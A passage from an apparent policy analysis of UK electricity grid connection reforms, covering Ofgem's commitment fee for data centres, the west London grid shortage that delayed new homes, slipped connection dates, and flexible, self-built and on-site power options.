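Ofgem's other defence is that the fee would barely affect the returns on a viable project. It modelled a 100 MW data centre that earned 14.7% a year without a fee. With the highest fee, the return fell to 14.2% if the site connected in 2029 and 13.0% if it connected in 2035. This assumed that the developer deposited cash, the most expensive way to provide the guarantee.

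Those figures are less reassuring for projects with a long wait. For the 2035 site, the highest fee cut the project's net present value (its total expected profit in today's money) by about a third, from £127 million to £84 million. The model also assumes the data centre gets built, so it includes the cost of tying up the money but not the risk of losing it.

#### Small sites and small companies

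The flat rate does not particularly penalise small sites. Those under 40 MW pay nothing, and smaller data centres on the transmission network tend to cost more per megawatt to build, so the fee is a smaller share of their cost. Based on Ofgem's average costs, the highest fee would be about 5.7% of the cost of a site between 50 and 100 MW, and 9.6% of the cost of one of 500 MW or more.

Small companies are at a disadvantage because they find it harder to borrow. In the model above, a data centre company with a 50% chance of success should hold its 200 MW place even at the highest fee. A hyperscaler could easily guarantee £142.5 million for such a site, but a small specialist with an identical site and the same chance of success might not find a bank willing to guarantee that sum.

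The milestones add to this advantage. A company needs a binding customer contract if it plans to lease or sell the data centre, but not if it plans to run the centre itself. The difference is reasonable, since a hyperscaler may be its own customer, but it still makes the process easier for the largest companies.

Ofgem's answer is convincing for a data centre due to connect in 2029, which should have a customer by now or be close to finding one. It is much less convincing for one due in 2034. If a developer can't raise the money that far ahead, the reason may be its small size more than the quality of its site.

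A specialist could sell the site to a larger company, so the country would not necessarily lose it. The greater risk is that specialists would stop looking for new sites if they had to sell early and cheaply. Neither Ofgem nor Frontier Economics has estimated how many viable projects would be lost that way. This uncertainty is a good reason to start near the bottom of the range, where the fee would already deter many weak projects, or to let the guarantee rise over time.

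### No decision by early December

Ofgem planned to set the level of the fee in the autumn and make its decisions "later in 2026". It appears to have made no decision by early December. It did move ahead with a similar policy for storage. Green (2026) reported in *UK regulator looks to cut down BESS interconnection backlog* on 23 September that Ofgem was minded to approve a financial commitment for battery projects.

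The data centre queue has not shrunk. *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Ofgem's figures published on 7 December show 75.8 GW across 373 projects, up from about 73 GW across 315 in July. Better counting may explain part of the increase. The net addition of 58 projects averages less than 50 MW each, which is also consistent with new applications on the regional networks, where developers can still apply.

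Unsurprisingly, few developers have left the queue. Until the fee takes effect, they can leave without paying it, and waiting costs them very little.

Little of this capacity could help a strategic project soon. According to the new figures, only 8.2 GW of the data centres in the queue are due to connect by 2030. If a quarter of that capacity left the queue, about 2 GW would become available for earlier connections.

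## What priority for data centres means for new homes

The Home Builders Federation, whose members build most of the new homes in England and Wales, complained to the BBC about where any released grid capacity would go. The government's examples of strategic projects in March did not include housing.

The Federation wanted housing to have priority as well as data centres. Steve Turner, its executive director, said it would be frustrating if policy favoured energy-hungry data centres over homes for families. According to Eastern Eye, he warned that leaving housing out "risks becoming an effective moratorium on new homes" wherever the grid is already short of capacity.

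In late March, ministers had only proposed letting data centres jump the queue ahead of housing, although Kobie (2026) wrote that the government had already authorised this.

In *Planning and Infrastructure Bill* (2025), its written evidence to Parliament that April, the Home Builders Federation welcomed the powers that ministers now plan to use, which would let them and Ofgem prioritise the connections queue. It suggested amendments on planning fees and sewers, but none to protect housing's place in the queue. So the Federation accepts that ministers may reorder the queue, but objects to who they would put first.

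CMS's *Grid Crunch* (2026) advised house builders to engage with the consultation so that the new rules would not systematically disadvantage them. The Federation does not appear to have published a response to the consultation or any later statement about it.

### How a housing estate gets power

A house builder normally applies to the DNO, which first checks its own cables and the nearest primary substation, a local substation that serves the surrounding neighbourhoods. It then has to check the grid supply point, a large substation where electricity leaves the transmission network and drops to a lower voltage for the regional one. A DNO with plenty of spare capacity on its own cables can still be unable to offer a connection if the grid supply point or the transmission lines feeding it are full.

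Engineers often measure these connections in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For homes, 1 MVA can be treated as equal to 1 MW. The Greater London Authority (GLA) estimated that about 200 homes need 1 MVA in its submission to the London Assembly's *Written evidence for Planning and Regeneration Committee* (2025). An estate that needs more than 1 MVA triggers a Transmission Impact Assessment, the upstream check that can leave a regional project waiting for work on the transmission network.

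House builders also tend to join the queue late. The GLA explained that data centre developers secure electricity many years before local planners hear about their projects, because a site is not viable without it. House builders often seek a connection offer only after they have planning permission. Even then, the offer does not hold a place in the queue until the builder accepts it, which costs money.

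### How a data centre can delay homes nearby

Suppose a grid supply point has 100 MW to spare. A developer signs an agreement for a 90 MW data centre, which leaves 10 MW. Over the next two years, several house builders each get planning permission for a 1,000-home estate in the same area. At the GLA's figure of 200 homes per megawatt, each estate needs 5 MW.

The first two estates take the remaining 10 MW. The third estate's builder applies to the DNO, but the Transmission Impact Assessment shows no spare capacity upstream. The builder gets a connection date in the late 2030s, after the expected completion of National Grid's reinforcement work in the area. Without the data centre, there would have been enough capacity for 20 estates.

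The result depends on how much power engineers assume each home needs. Energy Live News reported research by the consultancy Turley, which found that the industry typically assumes 4.5 kilovolt-amperes (kVA, a thousandth of an MVA) per home, although a new home may need only 1.8 kVA.

| Assumed load per home | Estates that fit without the data centre | Estates that fit with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kVA (GLA) | 20 | 2 |
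| 4.5 kVA (typical, according to Turley) | 22 | 2 |
| 1.8 kVA (Turley's estimate) | 55 | 5 |

If Turley is right, builders could connect about two and a half times as many homes without any new cables, though the data centre would still take nine-tenths of the capacity.

The third estate could be waiting for capacity that nobody is using. Network companies have generally assumed that a customer will need its full capacity from the day it connects, but data centres usually take years to build up their demand, so part of the 90 MW would go unused for much of that time. In west London, this gap between contracted and actual demand later made it possible to connect many of the delayed homes.

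A data centre that connects directly to the transmission network nearby, instead of to the DNO's network, can have the same effect because it may use lines that feed the grid supply point. West London Business, a business group, told the London Assembly that it wanted a simple way to see how National Grid splits capacity between DNOs and direct customers.

The data centre may be in a different area from the homes. The GLA reported that some developers run cables across several boroughs to reach a substation that can supply them sooner. A council could therefore lose grid capacity to a data centre that did not need its planning permission.

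### The west London shortage

West London is the best-documented case of data centres delaying new homes, and it happened without the government giving data centres priority. In April 2022 affordable housing developers told the Greater London Authority that they had received grid connection dates in the 2030s. The delays affected Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow, where Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks (SSEN) is the distribution network operator.

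The Greater London Authority's *West London Electrical Capacity Constraints*, a note sent to developers in July 2022, described a rapid influx of data centres. Their operators wanted to be close to the fibre optic cables that run along the M4 and across the Atlantic. SSEN was telling new applicants that it might not have enough capacity for them until 2035, though developments of fewer than 25 homes could still go ahead, case by case.

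Newspapers reported this as a ban, including The National in *West London faces housebuilding ban as electricity grid runs out of capacity* (2022). The GLA and the three boroughs rejected that description in August, saying that the long waits might delay some homes but that councils would still consider every planning application on its merits. Eddie Lavery, a Hillingdon councillor, called the story "somewhat scaremongering" in Data Center Dynamics' *GLA wants to change applications process to ease West London power crisis*, and said the council knew of no affected housing schemes in the borough.

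"Ban" was too strong a word, but a council could easily be unaware that new homes face long waits for a grid connection. Connection offers are confidential, and a builder with planning permission and a 2035 connection date does not have to tell the council that date.

#### How much of it was due to data centres

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of the shortage by cause. The GLA's 2022 note blamed data centres, which it said had taken SSEN's remaining capacity in west London for the rest of the decade. According to Data Center Dynamics, the GLA said that demand from data centres equalled demand from all other users combined. The London Assembly's *Can London's energy grid support new housing and economic growth?*, a 2025 inquiry, described the constraints as "largely due to" data centres.

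The Energy Networks Association blamed batteries as well as data centres, according to E&T's *West London homebuilding on pause as electricity grid hits capacity*. A June 2023 draft of the *West London Local Area Energy Plan* attributed the reserved capacity to data centres and redevelopment, which can include housing.

Parts of the local network were also full. According to SSEN's figures for 2021/22, peak load at the Southfield Road primary substation was 47.2 MVA, above its rating of 40 MVA. Removing a data centre from the transmission queue would not fix an overloaded local substation.

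Lavery also said that developers had reserved capacity for projects that might never happen. SSEN's own audit supported this. The Greater London Authority's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints Update* of November 2022 reported that the company had removed more than 200 MVA of requests from its queue in the affected areas, enough for about 40,000 homes at the GLA's planning figure. Data centres were probably the main cause of the shortage, but part of it came from contracts that customers were not going to use.

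#### The fix

In September 2022, five months after the developers warned of the problem, SSEN, National Grid and the system operator agreed on a first solution. A development could skip the wait for transmission upgrades if it needed less than 1 MVA, or if it increased its demand by no more than 1 MVA a year. They called this gradual increase ramping. It suits housing because builders usually complete an estate in stages. A 1,000-home estate that finished 200 homes a year would need about 1 MVA more each year, and could have its full 5 MVA after five years.

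SSEN then reviewed the offers it had made to 66 housing customers over the previous 18 months.

| Result of the ramping rule | Customers | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Could now connect | 42 | 60 MVA |
| Free of the transmission delay, but still facing some local constraints | 22 | 42 MVA |
| Still waiting for transmission upgrades | 2 | 45 MVA |

The rule therefore freed nearly all the customers from the transmission delay, though a third of them still faced problems on SSEN's own network. SSEN expected to complete local works within 18 to 36 months of a customer reaching its milestones. The two customers still subject to the transmission delay made up nearly a third of the capacity, so the rule helped the largest developments much less.

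The companies later allowed some developments to add more than 1 MVA a year. To qualify, a project had to appear in SSEN's forecasts, which meant the local planning authority had to have told SSEN about it.

SSEN also looked for capacity that existing customers had secured but were not using. Some had overestimated how many people would occupy their sites, while others had not made the investments they planned. The Greater London Authority's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints Update* (2025) reported that the search enabled SSEN to offer capacity or earlier connection dates to all 34 developers the GLA had identified as waiting in summer 2024, allowing 3,315 homes to go ahead.

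SSEN also tried to pay customers to use less power at busy times, or to supply some from generators and batteries. It sought 81 MW in May 2024 and another 160 MW in August, but fell short both times because the area had too little suitable equipment.

#### How many homes it affected

UK Property Forums' *GLA highlights the West London infrastructure squeeze* reported that about 5,300 homes were waiting in November 2022. In March 2024 the Greater London Authority reported that 7,800 homes could go ahead, and it published higher totals in 2025.

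| Date | Homes | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | About 5,300 | Waiting for a connection, on 19 sites |
| March 2024 | 7,800 | Unlocked so far, including 2,900 affordable homes |
| February 2025 | 11,690 | Unlocked on stalled sites with the GLA's help |
| February 2025 | 16,944 | All permitted homes known to have been unlocked |
| September 2025 | 12,674 | On 21 sites that the GLA had directly supported |
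| September 2025 | 8,969 | On 28 more sites that the network companies' measures had helped |

The two September figures add up to about 21,600 homes, the fullest count available. It probably misses some, because the GLA had to rely on surveys, councils and developers coming forward. At 200 homes per megawatt, these homes would need about 108 MW, roughly the capacity of one large data centre.

"Unlocked" means that a site has a way to get electricity, so the figures include homes not yet built. The London Assembly's *Data Centres delay housing delivery* (2025) misleadingly describes more than 12,000 homes as connected by early 2025. The GLA's figures also leave out how long each site waited and how many homes builders cancelled or made smaller in the meantime.

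#### Where things stand

By early 2025 the short-term problem was largely over for homes that were ready to be built. The GLA had worked with 74 developments of various kinds, and 56 had a confirmed connection point. Of the other 18, only one had planning permission and was ready to proceed. In September 2025 the GLA was still helping two housing schemes in the area.

West London is still short of grid capacity. In February 2025 National Grid expected to finish reinforcing the transmission network there in 2037. SSEN expected new local capacity to become available around Ealing from 2026, and around Iver and North Hyde from 2027. West London Business said the shortage was still holding up larger projects, and thought London was unlikely to meet its housing targets on time.

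In December 2025 the London Assembly's planning committee published *Gridlocked*, a report on the city's electricity constraints. The committee called for a separate planning category for data centres and a policy on them in the next London Plan, the Mayor's planning strategy. According to New Power's *GLA calls for more council involvement in NESO's regional plans* (2025), it also recommended that London's councils and the GLA get places on NESO's regional board. These changes would help planners see a shortage coming, which they could not do in 2022.

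No comparable count of delayed homes exists for 2026. In June the Mayor of London published a report that found 99 data centres in the city using about 760 MW at peak, and said that demand was putting unprecedented pressure on the networks.

The Mayor compared the 760 MW to the electricity use of 750,000 homes, which allows about 1 kW per home. The GLA's planning figure is 5 kW per home, so the same capacity would serve only about 152,000. The Mayor's comparison makes data centres sound larger, but a distribution network operator uses something closer to the GLA's figure when deciding whether an estate can connect.

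### How many homes are delayed elsewhere

There is much less evidence for the rest of the country. The Federation told Parliament in 2025 that delays over grid capacity had spread since 2022, and that 80% of small and medium-sized developers called them a barrier to building. That figure comes from an industry survey and counts companies, so it does not measure how many homes were waiting or for how long.

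A survey by the property firm Knight Frank found that a lack of power capacity was affecting around 15,000 new homes, which is the nearest thing to a national figure. The Negotiator's *Housebuilders blame National Grid for stalling completion of 15,000 new homes* reported the survey shortly before the 2024 general election. The survey did not establish how many of those homes were waiting because of data centres.

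The GLA's evidence suggests that west London was unusual, at least within the capital. As of September 2025, the GLA had not seen a shortage elsewhere in London that affected housing as badly. It had helped nine developments outside the three boroughs with connection delays, but these involved problems such as getting permission to lay cables across someone else's land, correcting land registration documents and speeding up design approvals. Priority for data centres would not directly affect any of these. Outside London, councils along the M4 towards Slough had told the GLA in 2022 that they might face similar shortages.

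House builders also have many problems unrelated to electricity. Housebuilder's *Wastewater issues stall almost 30,000 homes* (2025) reported the Federation's estimate that a lack of sewage capacity and inconsistent policy were holding up almost 30,000 homes. That is about twice Knight Frank's figure for power, although the two estimates come from different years and methods. The Federation also found that 80% of councils were short of planning staff.

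Faster grid connections were one of several proposals the Home Builders Federation made in July 2025. Specification Online's *Significant barriers preventing industry increasing house building* (2025) lists others, including loans for first-time buyers, more money for planning teams and funding to unlock affordable housing. The Federation's *Urgent government action needed to prevent London housing delivery collapse warns HBF* also lists electricity alongside weak demand from buyers and a new building safety levy.

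On this evidence, a lack of grid capacity can stop building in an area for years, but it does not explain most of the country's slow house building. That fits Turner's warning, which was about areas where capacity is already short.

### Would priority make the delays worse?

The March proposal could affect new homes indirectly. Priority would start on the transmission network, and nearly all homes connect to a regional network. But when a distribution network operator (DNO) needs more capacity at a grid supply point, it has to request it from the transmission network, where a strategic data centre may want the same capacity.

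Suppose the 90 MW data centre in the earlier example drops out, and the DNO wants its capacity for 18 more estates, or 18,000 homes. Under the proposal, NESO could offer that capacity first to a data centre on the government's list. None of the government's worked examples includes a DNO seeking capacity for homes, so it is unclear how NESO would treat the DNO's request.

Introducing priority on the transmission network first could put housing at a disadvantage. A strategic data centre that connects directly to that network could use its priority immediately, while a housing development on the list would have to wait for separate rules on the regional networks.

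#### Would homes get the capacity that speculative projects release?

The UK Government expects tougher rules for data centres to free capacity for other viable projects. West London's experience partly supports this, but shows that it can take years. When SSEN removed more than 200 MVA of requests in 2022, the GLA described the benefit to new developments as only "potential", because customers who already had contracts were ahead of them. Two years later, SSEN's search for unused capacity helped all 34 waiting developers.

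In that second case, SSEN allocated the capacity based on customers' places in the queue, how much they needed and when. Homes benefited because no strategic data centre had priority for it.

The reform is meant to replace stalled projects with real ones, but this would also leave less spare capacity for temporary fixes that help new homes connect. A speculative data centre reserves capacity but draws no power, which leaves some physical room on the network. In west London, ramping allowed homes to use room like this. A strategic data centre that took over the same capacity and got built would eventually use it.

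#### Where homes would be at risk

West London, the worst-affected area so far, has none of the five growth zones, so it would not lose grid capacity directly to them unless a zone drew on the same transmission lines. It could lose capacity if ministers also listed data centres outside the zones for priority.

Any effect on new homes is most likely near the zones, such as in the towns around Culham in Oxfordshire. A 500 MW zone would use as much capacity as 100,000 homes at the GLA's planning figure, but it would not necessarily take that capacity from homes. According to the GLA, new data centres have led to the construction of entire grid supply points, including one at Uxbridge Moor. A new substation could also serve housing if its owner built it with spare capacity.

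The Colne Valley Regional Park, which opposes data centres on the green belt west of London, told the London Assembly that a 50% expansion of the Iver substation would serve only data centres, although it could have served homes in west London. National Grid had justified the expansion by pointing to demand from data centres, which had paid large sums in advance for their connections. Without those customers, National Grid might have expanded the substation later or not at all.

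Turner's warning is therefore plausible for some places but unproven. In west London, a long shortage of grid capacity delayed thousands of homes, but most of those that were ready could go ahead within about three years, so "moratorium" overstates what happened there. However, network companies made this possible by using capacity that others had contracted for but did not yet need, and priority for large data centres could make that harder to repeat.

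### The government's reply

The government does not appear to have answered the Federation directly. CMS quotes a statement that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave to the BBC. In it, he said that data centres rely on access to the grid and that the reforms would help build "a wealthier and fairer Britain", but he did not mention housing.

In its consultation, the government said it would keep the connections process fair and open to all viable customers, and give priority to only a limited number of projects. It also named housing developments among the sources of growing electricity demand. It did not explain what would happen if a strategic data centre and a distribution network operator (DNO) serving new homes needed the same capacity.

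### Can housing count as strategic?

The proposal does not rule housing out. Ministers could add it to the list, and the Connections Accelerator Service already helps non-industrial projects such as hospitals.

A housing project could also have a sponsor, such as the housing department or a mayoral authority. The GLA told the London Assembly that it was working with DESNZ to design the service and would look for strategically important London projects that could get priority.

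A very large housing development would have the best chance of getting priority. A new town of 10,000 homes would need about 50 MW, the same as the port in one of the government's examples. A 1,000-home estate would need only 5 MW and would struggle to show national importance on its own. Hundreds of such estates together might matter more than the port, but a list of individual projects is a poor way to protect them.

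Ministers could instead reserve some capacity at a grid supply point for the DNO to share among homes and other small users as they become ready. The draft rules already allow NESO to reserve capacity for a growth zone that has no named developer, so reserving some for homes that do not yet have a builder would be a modest extension. The drawback, as with the data centre queue, is that the capacity would sit idle if the homes were never built.

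The GLA has asked for the simpler change of letting more estates skip the Transmission Impact Assessment. In May 2025 NESO and Ofgem raised the threshold from 1 MVA to 5 MVA in England and Wales, but only for generation. Applying the same threshold to demand would exempt estates of up to about 1,000 homes. This would mainly stop small developments from waiting more than a decade because of a problem they had barely contributed to. It would not create capacity, and 20 estates of 1,000 homes would still need 100 MW in total.

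New homes need little grid capacity, so reserving some for them would take relatively little from data centres. If ministers reserved 500 MW for a growth zone and a further 25 MW for the local distribution network operator, builders could connect about 5,000 homes with the 25 MW.

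## Why a better place in the queue may not bring power sooner

The UK government warned in an annex to the March consultation that its priority mechanisms "cannot guarantee earlier connection dates". A project with a better place in the queue is more likely to connect early, but the network company must also be able to build the equipment sooner. For that reason, the government called the dates in its worked examples illustrative.

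### What else sets the date

The queue determines which projects get capacity that already exists or that a network company plans to build. Bringing that capacity into service takes design work, land, planning consent, equipment and crews, even for a project at the front of the queue.

Suppose a 200 MW data centre moves to the front of the queue in January 2028, at a substation that needs another transformer before it can supply anyone new. Engineers spend a year on the design. The manufacturer then takes three years to build and deliver the transformer, which arrives in January 2032. Crews can connect it only when NESO agrees to switch off neighbouring equipment, and the first suitable slot is that summer. The data centre gets power in autumn 2032, and would wait just as long if nobody else were in the queue.

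The durations are invented, but they show why moving up the queue can achieve so little. Several of these jobs run at the same time, so the slowest determines the connection date. If the substation needed planning consent and got it in 2030, the project would still have to wait until 2032 for the transformer. If a dispute delayed consent until 2033, the transformer would arrive first and have to be stored.

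Priority in the British queue does not move a strategic data centre's transformer ahead of a manufacturer's earlier orders from other countries. Planned outages are also hard to bring forward. When crews switch off a circuit to work on it, the remaining circuits have to carry its load, so NESO tends to schedule the work for months when demand is low. A project that misses its slot can easily be delayed by most of a year.

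The government accepts that building times are a large part of the problem and blames decades of underinvestment in the networks. It listed separate reforms to planning, supply chains, skills, access to land and the process for arranging outages. It wants those reforms to help deliver 80 transmission projects it considers critical for clean power by 2030. Those projects will presumably need many of the same engineers and factories as the connections for strategic data centres.

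These limits matter most where the network is full. In the government's steel plant example, ranking the plant first got it one of the early places, but no ranking would have brought the 2038 reinforcement forward. The limits matter least when a strategic project takes over capacity that another project has given up, because the transmission owner may already have begun the work.

### Protected projects whose dates slipped

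NESO's reordering of the queue, known as TMO4+, has already tested whether promised connection dates hold. Some advanced projects were supposed to keep their connection date, connection point and position relative to other projects. These "protected" projects either had contracts to connect by the end of 2026 or had made significant progress and were due to connect by the end of 2027.

Most Protected Projects did not keep their connection dates. According to the final count in Ofgem's *Update on delays to connection dates for some TMO4+ Protected Projects* (2026), a letter of 6 February, 210 of the 340 projects that qualified (62%) would have their date or connection point changed. Only one of the 210 would have its connection point changed, and the rest would be delayed.

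Problems on the network accounted for about 135 of the delays, either alone or together with problems on the developer's side. The other 75 or so came from developers alone. Ofgem had not yet established the underlying causes, but it named several possibilities:

- changes in the generation and demand that engineers expected on the network
- inconsistent enforcement of developers' milestones
- trouble getting planning consent
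- shortages in the supply chain

NESO and the transmission owners first told the regulator about the risk in June 2025, but they could not supply a final list of affected projects until 23 January 2026. This suggests that for seven months they did not know exactly which of their own dates they could meet. They said that if they had followed the rules literally, some offers would have contained dates that had already passed.

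In October they asked Ofgem to excuse them from the obligation to keep the original terms. Ofgem refused, said it was "frustrated and disappointed", and told them to offer each project the earliest realistic date. The developers got new dates anyway, and the refusal mainly left Ofgem able to take enforcement action later. Ofgem also agreed to replace the 7.5-month deadline for issuing the reformed offers with a series of later ones.

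Protection under TMO4+ differs from the priority that ministers proposed for strategic demand, and the letter does not separate demand projects from generation or give the length of the delays. The comparison is still discouraging, because the delayed projects were close to connecting and the rules expressly preserved their dates. A strategic data centre that NESO moves forward to 2029 would have a newer date and less work completed.

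Ofgem's new price control, which determines what transmission owners can earn, rewards them for meeting connection dates and penalises them for missing them. This could tempt a company to offer cautious dates that it is sure to meet, so Ofgem may audit all of a company's offers if its dates are often unreasonably late.

### Nscale and Microsoft at Loughton

The best-known project harmed by a late grid connection is a data centre at Loughton in Essex that ministers had promoted as part of their AI strategy. Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres, pledged £2 billion for the site. According to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*, it would start at 50 MW, grow to 90 MW and hold about 23,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Nscale described it as the UK's largest AI data centre.

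Microsoft was to be the main customer. In September 2025 it announced that it would invest $30 billion in the UK by 2028, partly in a supercomputer at Loughton.

Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* that Nscale's Loughton site was due to receive its electricity by the end of 2026. In July 2026, Pratty (2026) wrote in *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* that the 90 MW connection would not be ready in time for the opening, which Nscale now planned for 2027. In late September, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that the connection could be delayed by several more years.

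On 18 October the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out. Microsoft confirmed it the next day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026).

The late connection is the obvious explanation for Microsoft's withdrawal, and Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026) gives it as the reason. But Dina (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*, points out that the Telegraph gave no reason. Microsoft said only that the decision "relates to a single site", as quoted in *Microsoft Walked Away From 23,040 GPUs Because the Grid Had No Power* (2026), from the investment newsletter Ad Valorem. That fits a problem with local power, since Microsoft kept its other deals with Nscale, which are worth $44 billion and include projects in Norway, Portugal and the United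 States.

Nscale says it is still committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power. The site has planning permission and would create 250 permanent jobs.

Loughton might have opened late even with a connection. The plot was still a scaffolding yard in March 2026, according to InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by TechRadar. Nscale's main site in Norway was also six months behind schedule in October, with 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW running. But the grid is likely to delay Loughton by years, rather than the months a late building would have added.

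#### Would priority have helped?

Nscale's Loughton site would probably not get power soon under the March proposals. Loughton is outside the five AI Growth Zones, so ministers had not committed to putting it on their list. According to InternetUA, UK Power Networks, the local distribution network operator, told Nscale to expect a wait until the early 2030s. If Nscale connects to the regional network, it would also have to wait for the later phase of the priority rules.

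The larger obstacle seems to be on the transmission network. According to Ad Valorem, UK Power Networks is waiting for transmission upgrades that it does not control. Nscale's description of a "London-wide grid issue" is consistent with that, although neither account identifies the upgrades. If Ad Valorem's account is right, UK Power Networks could move Nscale to the front of its queue and still be unable to supply it with power.

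The case does not prove that priority is useless, because none of the reports gives Nscale's place in the queue or says how much unused capacity other projects hold under contract. If a speculative data centre has reserved 90 MW on the same transmission lines, giving that capacity to Nscale could bring the date forward by years. But if the shortage covers the whole of London, Nscale would be taking that capacity from other customers, including house builders.

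Loughton also illustrates a problem with Ofgem's planned commitment fee. A 90 MW project would have to guarantee between £21 million and £64 million, and later show that it had a customer. Nscale had one of the richest companies in the world as a customer, but lost it while waiting for a connection. By that test, the project now looks more speculative than it did a year ago, although the site and developer are the same.

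### Flexible connections

A normal connection is "firm", meaning the site can draw its full capacity whenever the network is working normally, so engineers must plan for the worst hour of the year. A customer that accepts less power in that hour may be able to connect before the reinforcement is finished.

The UK Government distinguishes three kinds of flexible connection:

- **Non-firm:** the network operator can reduce the site's power when the network is short of capacity.
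- **Ramped:** the site's allowance rises in steps, as in west London.
- **Profiled:** the allowance follows a predictable daily or seasonal pattern.

#### How a few hours can make room for 100 MW

Suppose a substation can supply 500 MW and its existing customers use 470 MW at their winter peak. A data centre that wants 100 MW of firm capacity has to wait for reinforcement, because only 30 MW is free at the peak. But most customers use far less than their peak for nearly all the year. In this example, their demand goes above 400 MW for only 80 hours a year, mostly on cold weekday evenings.

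| Existing demand | Hours a year | Power left for the data centre | Largest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 400 MW | 8,680 | 100 MW | None |
| 400 to 425 MW | 45 | At least 75 MW | 25 MW |
| 425 to 450 MW | 25 | At least 50 MW | 50 MW |
| 450 to 470 MW | 10 | At least 30 MW | 70 MW |

Even if the operator made the largest cut in every one of those hours, the data centre would lose about 3,100 megawatt-hours a year, less than 0.4% of what it would use at full power all year. In return, it could be connected years earlier.

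A second data centre would make the problem much worse. Two 100 MW sites running day and night would leave only 300 MW for everyone else, and existing demand might exceed that for thousands of hours a year. Flexible connections therefore work best for the first few large users in an area where demand rises and falls, and would free much less capacity where data centres already take most of the power.

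#### What a data centre can turn down

A data centre can pause some of its computing, move it to another site, or keep everything running on batteries or generators. The choice depends on the work. A company training an AI model can save its progress, stop for two hours and resume. It can't do that with a service that answers customers' questions, although it may be able to send some of them to computers elsewhere. A co-location site has even less choice, because its tenants own the machines.

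Batteries avoid the interruption but have to be large. Covering the deepest cut in the table for four hours would take a 280 megawatt-hour battery, which would need time to recharge before the next evening.

Stopping the computers is also expensive. AI chips cost a great deal and become outdated within a few years, so a data centre operator wants them busy all the time. Losing 0.4% of a year's work is a small sacrifice for an early start, but a lender will want assurance that the loss can't rise to 10%. A data centre would be much easier to finance if its contract capped the hours of interruption than if the grid operator could cut power whenever it needed to.

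A ramped connection is less demanding for the operator. Most data centres build up their demand over years anyway, so many could accept a rising allowance with little effect on their plans. Nscale, for example, already planned to grow from 50 MW to 90 MW at Loughton. The reports describe a lack of sufficient power there, but they don't make clear whether a smaller supply could come sooner.

Sites that already have a connection may also have room. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, mapped the sector and found that much of its capacity is unused. Some operators will be keeping it for customers who have signed up but not moved in, and older buildings may not suit AI chips. Even so, filling existing sites would need far less new network than building new ones.

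#### Voluntary or compulsory

In March, the UK Government was considering a compulsory minimum level of flexibility for very large users. It was also considering a voluntary approach, under which other projects could accept flexibility in return for earlier or cheaper access to the grid.

Energy UK and some respondents to Ofgem's call for input supported rewarding flexible projects with faster connections, and west London's ramping rule shows that the idea can work for homes.

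Requiring every data centre to reduce its load is harder to justify. One running hospital systems might be unable to do so safely, and one in an area with plenty of spare capacity would gain little from promising to. The government said it would define any requirement clearly and consider whether investors would still fund the projects. At that stage it was asking for views and had not proposed a rule.

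It also asked whether the risks would differ if operators cut power only during emergencies, on winter peak days or in normal operation. The timing affects how much grid capacity the cuts would free. A national system emergency usually means that the country is short of generation. A data centre that cuts its load only then would help to prevent blackouts, but it would not free capacity at a heavily loaded substation where demand peaks on a different day. To connect early, it would have to respond to limits on its own part of the network.

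### Developers building their own connections

The transmission owner normally builds the high-voltage equipment that links a large site to the network. Under "self-build", the developer designs and builds some of it instead, and sometimes owns it afterwards.

For example, a growth zone might need a new substation and five kilometres of high-voltage cable. If the transmission owner's engineers are busy with other projects until 2030, the developer could hire its own contractor and start in 2028. It could also pay extra for an earlier delivery slot, a cost that a regulated company might struggle to justify to Ofgem.

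Ministers and Ofgem both favour letting developers build their own high-voltage infrastructure. In November 2025 the government promised to work with Ofgem on ways to do this in AI Growth Zones. Self-build is now part of Connect, along with simpler procedures for high-voltage connections and wider use of flexible ones. According to CMS, Connect is partly meant to help regulation keep up with a greater variety of network infrastructure. In July the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) said the reforms offered new opportunities for investors in grid solutions, and it expected more proposals in the second half of the year.

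The main weakness of self-build is that a developer can build only its own end of the connection. If the growth zone's substation is ready in 2031 but the lines that feed it are full until 2034, the developer gains nothing by finishing early. The transmission owner must also approve the design, and NESO must still arrange an outage to join the new equipment to the old. According to Ad Valorem, the upgrades missing at Loughton are deep in the transmission network, where self-build would not help Nscale.

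Self-build also creates a risk for other customers. A developer has good reason to build a substation just large enough for its own site, while a network company might have added room for a housing estate or a factory. If the developer later goes bankrupt, someone has to take over equipment that the network may depend on. Ofgem could require developers to include spare bays and give the transmission owner a right to buy the assets, but each condition would add delay to self-build, which is meant to save time.

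Self-build also favours companies that can pay for a substation years before the site earns any money, so it may not help a port that needs 50 MW.

### Generating power on site

Developers who cannot wait for a grid connection can generate their own electricity, and many in the UK seem to be planning to. InternetUA, citing TechRadar, reports that the developers of about 100 data centres intend to build gas power stations. Some of those plans may be as speculative as the applications in the grid queue.

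Nscale is one of the companies looking at gas. The Energy Mag's *Nscale's £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay* reports that Nscale has talked to Bloom Energy, a Californian company whose fuel cells can run on natural gas. Fuel cells produce electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning the gas, which reduces local air pollution but still releases carbon dioxide.

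An efficient gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour it generates. At that rate, supplying 50 MW around the clock would emit about 175,000 tonnes a year, or about a million tonnes over a six-year wait for a connection.

The Covenant supports on-site generation only for "exceptionally strategic" data centres, under strict conditions, while they wait for a grid connection. Other developers can presumably still seek permission for a gas plant, but without the government's help.

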